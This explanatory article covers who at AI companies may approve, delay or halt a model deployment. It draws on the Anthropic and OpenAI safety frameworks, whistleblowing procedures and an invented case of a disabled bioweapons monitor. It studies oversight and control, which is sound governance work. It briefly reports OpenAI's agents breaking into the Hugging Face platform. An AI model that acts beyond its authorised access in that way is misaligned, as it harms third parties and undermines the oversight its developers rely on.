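# Duties and Powers of Employees to Escalate or Halt AI Deployments

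## What it means to escalate, halt or sign for an AI deployment

The duties and powers of employees to escalate or halt AI deployments are the rules on what people inside an AI company can and must do when it trains, uses or sells a model in breach of the law or its own safety rules. Some of these rules come from the companies. Since 2023, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess severe risks (for instance, help with building biological weapons) and decide whether to go ahead. Other rules come from employment law, company law and recent AI statutes.

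The practical questions are who can delay or stop a model, who has to respond when several people have signed for it, and what obligations a senior executive has after learning of a breach and doing nothing. These are hard to answer without clear definitions. Deployment here means putting a model to use, either externally, by customers or the public, or internally, by only the company's own staff and systems. To halt is to stop a training run, block a planned deployment, or withdraw or restrict a model already in use. To escalate is to pass a concern to someone with more authority, inside or outside the company. Noncompliance is failing to do what the safety framework or the law requires, and remediation is correcting that failure.

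### Where a model can be stopped

A company can halt work on a model before training starts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely, and described steps his company had taken. One was to delay its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first large phase of training, from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). No incident prompted the delay. Amodei may extend it if the company's safety and security work disappoints him in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

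Once training is under way, a company has different reasons to stop. A model still in training cannot yet harm customers, but a thief who copies its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the company's safeguards. Some faults may also be detectable only during training. For these reasons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" capability level, even if the company does not plan to release them.

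The next gate is internal deployment, and outsiders see little of it. Staff may use a new model to write code or run research long before customers can use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review before internal deployment, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separates approval for continued development and internal use from approval for deployment. This gate matters most for models that are never released, because a company that reviewed models only at public launch would never review them. The journalist Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, mentions one such model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and has no plans to ship.

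When people speak of stopping a release, most mean stopping external deployment. After that point, a halt takes something away from people who already use the model, and it can be partial. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's framework, the company could block some of the model's responses, switch users to a weaker model in one subject area, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. If those measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model.

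A company that promises to halt deployment under certain conditions has not necessarily promised to halt development, or the reverse. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, but only six did both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for deployment alone, and Magic and NVIDIA for development alone. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, restricts deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary safeguards against misuse, and pauses further development if it cannot achieve the necessary security. An employee who wants to invoke a company's promise to stop therefore has to check whether it covers deployment, development or both.

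### Powers, duties and protections

Five things tend to get confused in discussions of who is "responsible" for a release. The people in the table are invented.

| | What it consists of | A person who could have it without the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Power to halt | Authority to stop training, block a deployment, or withdraw or restrict a model | An operations lead who may take a faulty service offline at night but has no say in launches |
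| Power to approve | Authority to let a step go ahead | A sales director who signs off a launch and cannot recall the model afterwards |
| Duty to report | An obligation to tell someone about a problem | A contractor whose terms of work oblige her to pass on any safety fault she notices |
| Duty to remedy | An obligation to put the problem right | A technician who has to repair a broken filter while the model keeps running |
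| Legal protection | A ban on punishing someone for reporting or refusing | A researcher whom the company may not dismiss for writing to a regulator, and whose letter stops nothing |

Before a release, the power to approve is nearly the same as the power to halt, because a person whose approval is required can block the launch by refusing to sign. After the launch, that person may have no further approval to withhold. Even before a launch, not everyone the company consults has a veto. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. A release can therefore go ahead even if a member of the advisory group objects.

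The duty to report and the duty to remedy usually fall on different people. An engineer who reports a fault may have done all her job requires, while the people who receive the report still have to address it. OpenAI's procedure for safety incidents lists escalation by employees as one way of detecting an incident, alongside automated monitoring, user complaints and press inquiries, and assigns investigation and containment to response teams. It also matters whether a company requires its staff to report or only allows them to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises staff a channel for reporting possible noncompliance, anonymously if they wish, but this commitment by the company does not by itself require employees to use the channel.

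Legal protection limits how an employer may treat an employee, but it does not itself halt a deployment. It also tends to cover only particular acts. A protected report is a disclosure for which the law forbids the employer to punish the employee, and a law that covers disclosures may not cover a refusal to carry out an instruction. A whistleblowing statute may also do little for a manager who is removed for cancelling a launch, even if she clearly had the authority to cancel it, because she has disclosed nothing.

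### Authority and access

Formal authority over a deployment is what the company's rules or the law allow a person to decide. Switching off a running model also takes technical access, which means an account with the right permissions and sometimes a colleague to confirm the command. Often the person with the authority doesn't have the access. A chief executive may be entitled to withdraw a model but not know which system to log into, while an infrastructure engineer may be able to shut the service down in a minute but face dismissal for doing so without permission.

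Companies deliberately limit technical access to their models. OpenAI's controls on access to unreleased model weights include approval by more than one party. In October 2024, Anthropic planned similar controls, along with role-based permissions and temporary access to weights, according to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026). For models advanced enough to automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that would restrict even a company's chief executive. These measures are meant to prevent theft and misuse. They could also slow an emergency halt, depending on how a company builds them, because permission to copy a model can be separate from permission to stop serving it. A company that wants a safety officer to be able to stop a model has to give the officer that permission in advance or name someone who must carry out the officer's order.

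Access without authority can also do damage, because a software setting can have the same effect as a formal decision to waive a safeguard. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. Constantin recounts that a software flag meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the record-keeping on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

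### What a signature can mean

When a senior person signs a release document, the signature can carry at least three meanings, and the differences show when something goes wrong.

Signing can mean approving the release, and an approval can be unwise without being false. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it.

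A signature can also certify facts. Anthropic's periodic risk reports describe the safeguards in place on a stated date, and someone who certified such a description would be making a claim that is either true or false on that date. The weakness is that an executive seldom checks safeguards herself and relies on what her staff tell her. It therefore matters whether she certifies that a monitor is running, or only that it is running to her knowledge after reasonable inquiry.

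A signature may also mean that the signer accepts responsibility for what follows. OpenAI's rules come close to this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces a passage that gives the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, the job of "accepting any residual risks". Accepting a risk on the company's behalf means deciding that the company will live with it. It is not a promise to pay damages personally or to monitor the model for as long as it runs. If a company wants the signer to keep monitoring the model, it should put that duty in writing, because otherwise the signer can later claim to have agreed to less.

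### A case with three signers

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it.

An AI company is about to release a new model to the public. It has promised in its published safety framework to run an automated monitor that checks conversations for attempts to get help with biological weapons and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers. The chief executive, the safety officer and the head of product sign the release document, which lists the monitor among the safeguards in place. The company then releases the model, though nobody has written down whether the signatures approve the release, certify the list of safeguards or accept responsibility for the outcome.

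Ten days later an engineer working on something else finds that the monitor is off. The model still refuses most dangerous requests by itself, and nobody knows of any harm. The engineer can see the monitor's settings but cannot change them or take the model offline. She writes to all three signers that afternoon, and each can see that the other two have the message.

The company needs a rule for withdrawing a model as well as a rule for releasing it, because the meaning of "approve" does not settle whether someone who signed for the release can later force a withdrawal. If the release required three signatures and one signer changes her mind, one could argue that a condition of the release is no longer met, so the model has to come down. One could equally argue that the approvals were needed only for the initial release, and that withdrawal is a new decision that belongs to the chief executive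 alone.

Besides turning the monitor back on, someone has to decide whether the model stays available in the meantime, establish how long the monitor was off, review the conversations it missed, and find out whether the company must report to a regulator. These duties could fall to the safety officer, who has the closest connection to the broken promise; the head of product, who runs the service; or the chief executive, who can give orders to both.

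Reviewing past use can be the larger part of the work. When Anthropic reviewed the conversations its classifiers had missed, it used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search roughly 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 people. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

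In this case, the chief executive reads the message but answers nobody and gives no instruction, and the model keeps running without its monitor. Doing nothing could also mean that he never opened the message, or that he read it, weighed the danger and chose to keep the model running during repairs, which would be a decision, though perhaps a bad one.

The example leaves open when the monitor was switched off, because the answers may depend on it. If the monitor was already off on the day of release, the list of safeguards was false when the three signed, whether or not they knew. If somebody switched it off on the sixth day, the list was true when they signed, but the company has failed to keep a promise. Anthropic's framework addresses the second situation. Once the company has described a safeguard in a risk report, it undertakes either to keep its practice in line with the description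 or to track and report noteworthy deviations. Under such a rule, a lapse that the company reports does not necessarily breach the framework, and failing to report one is more serious.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on these questions comes from the companies' own documents, statutes, public agreements, and court decisions on the liability of directors and officers. It also comes from some recorded episodes in which people questioned or delayed a release, experiments on how people behave when they share responsibility, and industries where workers have long had the authority to stop dangerous tasks.

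Most of the available information directly about AI companies concerns written rules. Companies publish their frameworks, and California now requires large developers to do so. What happens under the rules mostly stays inside the companies. If a safety officer blocks a launch that the company never announced, the public has no reason to ask why it didn't happen. Reports of noncompliance are equally hard to follow from outside. Anthropic, for example, commits to updating its board on them quarterly, but says only that it "may" notify the public of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

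In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and listed four shortfalls, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. They included a round of evaluations that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The missing classifiers were a much more serious lapse, and that account also rests on the company's own report. Both cases show that a developer can fall short of its framework and later admit it, but they are not evidence that an employee who had noticed in time could have stopped anything. The training delay of November 2026 is good evidence that a chief executive can halt a project when he wants to. It is much harder to find out how a company responds when the person who wants the halt is three levels below him.

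## Who may approve, delay or stop a release under the companies' written frameworks

A safety framework can set conditions for a halt without naming anyone who may order one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting and arrangements for accountability as separate elements. An employee who wants to stop a release needs both, because she has to show that the condition holds and then find the person authorized to order the halt.

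A release decision can involve four roles: assessing the risk, advising on it, deciding, and overruling the decision. The large developers mostly leave assessment and advice to specialists and the decision to executives. They differ most in who, if anyone, can overrule those executives.

### Anthropic

The rules described here come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was the fifth version of the year.

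Anthropic makes most decisions using a Risk Report. Every three to six months, it sets out in one of these reports how dangerous its models are, what safeguards it has in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Its own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Other staff then look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. The August 2026 report also includes a review by the company's own model, in a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who make the final decision.

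The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision afterwards, along with the report and the internal comments, but ordinarily neither has to agree to it. The Trust is a separate oversight body that advises the leadership on major decisions about AI risk and can appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

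The board and the Trust do both have to approve the Risk Report if what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, so either could block the decision. In this analysis, the company would argue that its models add relatively little risk, given the risk that other developers' models already create. Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the role is "major". That judgment will probably fall to the chief executive and the RSO, who lose their exclusive say if the answer is yes.

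Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, which leaves another gap. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy's rule on board and Trust approval covers only Risk Reports. For some powerful models that only staff use, the check may come after deployment, when the next Risk Report has to discuss how the company decided to deploy them and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

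The RSO's other powers partly fill this gap. The officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", which would seem to include a release between reports. The RSO also reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, and makes judgment calls on what the policy means, so the RSO's reading of the rules may settle the matter when an employee believes that a launch breaks them. The policy's governance section has no provision on who appoints the RSO or on what grounds the company may remove one, and an officer who expects to be dismissed for refusing approval has less power than the wording suggests.

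Outside reviewers can criticise a Risk Report but cannot stop a release. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

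### The 2026 change to Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework contained a much simpler promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. In principle, an employee could compare a model's capabilities with its safeguards to judge whether the promise required the company to stop.

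Version 3.0, which Anthropic announced on February 24, 2026, split that promise into plans and recommendations. The company expects to carry out the plans whatever its competitors do. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

The difference is clearest for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model protect it so well that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse it. Anthropic itself plans only to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now and extend them to cover more of the likely routes to such a weapon. If an employee found that the company met its own plan but not the recommendation, that would not be a breach.

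Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but wanted to prepare for it.

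Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, gave further reasons when it came out. He pointed out that earlier versions had left room to loosen the commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Many readers had still taken them as an unconditional promise to pause, and he held Anthropic responsible for that impression. He also believed that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. In 2024, for example, Anthropic dropped a three-month testing cycle because, according to the policy's changelog, it had pushed teams to test often rather than well.

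The new policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
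- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Most employees would struggle to invoke these promises, because they would need to know what rival companies are about to build and how well those companies protect it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it considers appropriate. This helps an executive who wants to stop, but it isn't a commitment that employees can hold executives to. In November 2026 the company announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*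 (2026), a Swedish report that cites the *Financial Times*.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, argued that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also objected to the separate compliance framework that Anthropic wrote alongside its main policy, saying that it is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the exchange that followed, in which Dario Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strictly filtering biology questions and delaying a model called Mythos. thezvi agrees that these were large sacrifices but thinks outside circumstances forced several of them.

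Amodei's list of costly past choices is good evidence that Anthropic's present leaders will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. It does not fully answer the charge, because a commitment matters most when the leaders do not want to keep it or when others have replaced them. Amodei has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that he does not explain how the company would find this out.

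The best defence of the change is that the old promise may have offered little protection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Both points seem right. An employee who relied on the old promise in a crisis might have seen the board amend it within days. But the company would have had to amend it publicly, so she and everyone else would have had a clear sign that something had changed.

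### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends, the leadership decides, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees. OpenAI describes the SAG as a group of leaders from different parts of the company, so the advice also comes from management. When OpenAI created the SAG, it also made the group responsible for a fast-track process for emergencies.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, adds a condition to this route. The company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it enough. When it accepts a risk, it must record why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning may no longer hold. That record could help an employee more than a general right to object. In the invented case of the three signers, if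 the written reasoning had depended on a working monitor, the engineer could show that the grounds for the release had lapsed without having to win an argument about how dangerous the model is.

OpenAI also has a Head of Preparedness, who is closer to the evidence than the leadership. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job includes setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards or deployment restrictions. The same report describes this work as feeding into release decisions, so the job may not include the power to stop a release. Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, took the post in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

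Six months later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. The company disputes this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Even by the company's account, management controls the reporting line of the specialists who assess the risks.

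OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the best claim to independence, and its powers have grown. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its leaders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. That September it became an independent oversight committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, with the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said at the time that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model and would keep receiving reports on current and future models. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) again described the committee's role as oversight of major model releases.

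The committee's power rests most firmly on the agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, summarises the main terms. The nonprofit alone appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The corporation must consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions, and the SSC can require it to reduce risks, including by halting a release. The SSC can therefore stop a launch that the chief executive wants, which the SAG cannot do.

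The SSC's power to halt a release is weaker than a rule requiring its approval for every release, because a launch goes ahead unless the committee steps in. The committee also relies heavily on the company's reports for information. Its power to halt concerns releases, so it is less clear what it could do about a training run or a model that only staff use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. But the company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Read literally, this makes the review compulsory but the involvement of either body optional. This may only be loose wording in a blog post, and the formal framework is the better guide to the rules. Still, an employee who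 thought the SAG had to see a decision would want OpenAI to clarify this.

The same account describes a system called the Control Room, which can cut off further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of receiving a stop instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary. OpenAI built the control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so individual research teams do not have to build their own off switch. This solves much of the problem of technical access for research, but it does not settle who may give the instruction, or whether a junior researcher who gave it on her own judgment would get in trouble.

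OpenAI's rules may soon change again. The company began revising its *Preparedness Framework* after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the company's "Critical" level for the first time, in cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

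Under a rule of that kind, work would stop unless somebody made the case for continuing, whereas under the SSC's power a release continues unless somebody objects. An employee who wanted a halt would only have to show that the documentation was incomplete. OpenAI already applies something similar to its research systems. In a briefing covered by Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said of the new requirements that "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

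### Five other developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) had published frameworks by the end of 2025. This section describes the 2025 versions, but companies revise these documents often.

Google DeepMind relies on councils of its own employees, including its AGI Safety Council, to approve some releases. A model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels can go on general release only after the appropriate council has accepted a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

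At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on a written recommendation. Employees can raise concerns anonymously through the company's usual channels. Microsoft and OpenAI also once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which approved either company's deployments above a certain level of capability (OpenAI, 2023).

If a model crosses a critical threshold, Amazon's evaluators report it to the senior vice president in charge of developing it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the safeguards and decide whether to launch. Meta gives the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI planned to give each main area of risk an owner, and to temporarily shut a system down completely if running it would materially raise the chance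 of a catastrophe. It did not say who would order the shutdown.

| Company | Who assesses or advises | Who decides | Who else can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal specialists, with comments from staff and some outsiders | Chief executive and RSO | Board and Trust, if comparison with competitors plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Safety specialists and the SAG | Company leadership | SSC |
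| Google DeepMind | Teams that test the model and write the safety case | Internal councils | Nobody named |
| Microsoft | Teams that test the model and write the recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named |
| Amazon | Evaluation team | Senior leadership | Nobody named |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Nobody named |
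| SpaceXAI | Risk owners | Nobody named | Nobody named |

### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

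One governance criterion was whether a company has an executive dedicated to managing risk. The median score was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored zero. Anthropic scored 75%, presumably because of its RSO. Seven companies scored 0% on having an internal audit team, which independently checks whether the company follows its own rules.

These figures measure what the companies wrote down. A company may have an audit department and still score zero because its safety framework never mentions it. Another may score high by creating an impressive post, then ignore the person in it. But a zero is still bad for employees, even at a company with good practices, because an unwritten arrangement is hard to rely on when a manager can deny it exists or change it without telling anyone.

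Some of the scores are for documents that have since been replaced. Anthropic's result predates version 3 of its policy, which kept the RSO and added the Risk Reports and the approval rule for comparisons with competitors. The policy also provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound. OpenAI has since filled the post of Head of Preparedness and started to rewrite its framework. Executives at both companies still make the final decision on an ordinary release.

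### Whether an employee or a single signer can block a release

None of these seven frameworks lets an ordinary employee halt a deployment. Staff can report problems, anonymously at some companies, but someone more senior decides what happens to the model. Companies may give employees more authority in unpublished operating rules, so an employee would have to check her own company's internal documents. Many technology firms let the engineer on duty take down a faulty service, and an AI company could apply the same rule to a model with a missing safeguard.

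Anthropic's staff have one unusual way to raise an objection above the chief executive. The company shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal cuts with all staff who have regular clearance. It must also send the internal comments on a report to the board and the Trust along with the decision, so a researcher who objects in those comments can expect both bodies to receive the objection. They receive it after the chief executive and the RSO have decided, so it may influence the next decision more than the current one.

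It is less clear whether the RSO can veto a release. Anthropic's policy makes the chief executive and the RSO joint decision-makers but has no rule for disagreements between them. On one reading, a joint decision needs both of them, so either can block a release. The RSO's separate duty to approve deployment decisions supports this reading, since approval means little if a release can go ahead without it. On the other reading, the chief executive prevails in a deadlock as the more senior of the two.

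The first reading fits the text better, but a determined chief executive could easily get around it by appointing a different RSO. He could not rewrite the rule alone, because he and the RSO propose changes to the policy and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. A dispute might therefore reach the board anyway, but only if he or the RSO took it there.

Anthropic's rule on redactions, in the same document, is clearer. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each judge that a Risk Report meets the definition of significantly redacted, and for the most capable models that judgment triggers an external review. The same wording for releases would let any one of the listed people stop a launch, but Anthropic has not adopted it.

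Anthropic's wording would not help the three signers in the invented case either, because it does not settle whether someone who approved a release can later force its withdrawal. A sentence in the framework could settle this, for example by making the approval lapse if a listed safeguard stops working.

### Executives or an independent veto

Executives have a good claim to the final decision because they can weigh more of what is at stake. Someone whose only job is to prevent harm may refuse too often, since they get the blame for a bad release and little credit for a useful one. Executives can also carry out their decisions, by moving staff to repair a safeguard or postponing a contract. If one person clearly makes the decision, the company and the courts know whom to hold responsible. A committee can make responsibility less clear, since a chief executive may later point out that the committee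 raised no objection.

The same executives have the most to gain from a launch, which creates a conflict of interest. ETV Bharat reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. Delaying a major model before such a listing could cost its leaders a great deal of money, while much of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on people outside the company. Writing about the case for legislation, Amodei himself said that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The conflict of interest behind his remark also exists inside companies. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this argument in 2024, when it replaced a committee that included its chief executive with an independent one.

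An independent veto is most valuable where commercial pressure is most likely to distort an executive's judgment. Anthropic sensibly requires its board and Trust to agree when the justification is that competitors are doing it anyway, but the people under pressure will probably decide whether that requirement applies. OpenAI's committee can step in on any release, but the release does not have to wait for the committee. A stronger rule would require independent approval for every model above a stated level of capability, although this would cause some delay and a busy committee might approve whatever it receives.

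Even that rule would do little about the missing monitor. The committee would have approved the model based on a list of safeguards, and it would learn that one was off only if somebody told it. In the invented case, the engineer wrote to the three people who had signed the release, none of whom sits on an independent committee.

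## Who must respond when an employee reports a breach

An engineer who finds a safeguard switched off usually needs someone else to switch it back on. Large AI developers have procedures for receiving such reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs. Both companies explain in some detail how to send a report, but they are much less specific about who must then correct the problem and how soon.

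### One report at Anthropic

Anthropic's noncompliance policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Separate internal policies cover other misconduct. Those policies were not public when the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, examined the first version of the noncompliance policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic released a revised version to its staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly in March.

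An employee who suspects that a team has skipped a required safeguard can begin with an informal question, an option that the February revision introduced. This suits employees who aren't sure whether what they have seen breaks the rules, and many will be unsure because the RSP leaves a good deal to judgment.

Under the RSP, Anthropic undertakes to investigate a formal report promptly, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the evidence supports the report, and to document both the report and the findings. Anthropic makes none of these promises there for an informal question, so an employee who wants a record should make it clear that she is filing a report.

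An employee can file a report by email or anonymously. Under the first version of the policy, anonymous reports went through a tool from an outside supplier, NAVEX. Reports go to the RSO by default, but the employee can choose another senior leader instead. The RSP requires the company to include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO among the choices. This helps because the RSO approves deployment decisions and may have approved the one she is complaining about. It helps less if her complaint is about the chief executive, since an executive outside the RSO's reporting line probably still answers to him.

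Complaints about the RSO follow a stricter rule. Under the December 2025 version of the noncompliance policy, they went to Anthropic's president. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires at least one recipient to be a board member. If the two documents differ, an employee has good grounds for relying on the RSP, because the board approves changes to it.

The rule still has gaps. It does not exclude a board member who is also an executive, and no similar rule covers complaints about the chief executive. It also applies only where a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO". A report that a monitor is off may not meet that condition, because on its face it concerns software, even if the RSO approved the release that depended on the monitor.

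The board should eventually hear about every report, because its quarterly updates include those that Anthropic did not find to be correct. Anthropic must tell the board promptly if it determines that a report is correct and involves a material safety risk, but this duty never arises if the company doesn't start an investigation. The quarterly update is a better safeguard against inaction because it depends only on Anthropic having received a report. The board would get the most out of the update by asking how long each report had been open.

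### Who has to correct the breach

Anthropic tells employees to report suspected breaches and requires managers to escalate them immediately. The duty to correct a breach belongs to the company as a whole, since the RSP's promises to investigate and take corrective action all begin with "we".

The RSO comes closest to being the person assigned to respond, since the officer's duties include "receiving and addressing" reports of potential noncompliance. The RSP does not specify whether addressing a report means ordering a repair or looking into the matter and deciding that nothing more is necessary. It also does not require the RSO to confirm that a repair has worked.

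One can reasonably argue for placing the duty on the company, because the duty then survives when an officer resigns, and a repair may need people from several teams. But an employee will struggle to hold any particular person to it. If the RSO asks an engineering manager to restore a safeguard and the manager fails to do so, Anthropic has broken its promise, but it is unclear whether the RSO or the manager has broken one.

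The RSP also sets no deadline for investigating or correcting a breach. It does not require Anthropic to pause a deployment during an investigation, so a model can stay in use until the investigation ends unless an executive orders a pause. The policy gives the employee no right to appeal the outcome.

Some checks could catch an ignored report later. Anthropic's annual outside review of its main procedures could cover how the company handled reports. According to AIWI, Anthropic was also the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its internal whistleblowing system, but AIWI had no details of what the company would measure. Outsiders could judge whether the system works if Anthropic published how many reports it received, how long it took to resolve them and how often it found a breach.

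As well as complaints, Anthropic's policy lists refusing to take part in a suspected breach as protected activity. An engineer could therefore decline an instruction to switch off a required monitor, and the company has promised not to punish her for it. Her refusal can prevent a breach if she is the only person available with the right access, but not if a colleague is willing to switch the monitor off.

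How far a court would enforce the promise is less certain. The first version described internal reports about RSP breaches as legally protected, and AIWI wanted Anthropic to clarify the legal basis for this. A company's promise not to retaliate can be weaker than a statutory ban, particularly in the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

### OpenAI's two procedures

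In its 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. The two groups get very different treatment.

At OpenAI, a misconduct report leads to an investigation. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews those involved. It gives the employee an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances, and it may also notify the board's Audit Committee. The investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.

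At OpenAI, a safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which reviews it with subject-matter experts. They ask whether the right people have made, or are making, an informed decision. If so, the matter can end there. If not, Compliance can take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. It will tell the employee when the review is over, but sets no deadline.

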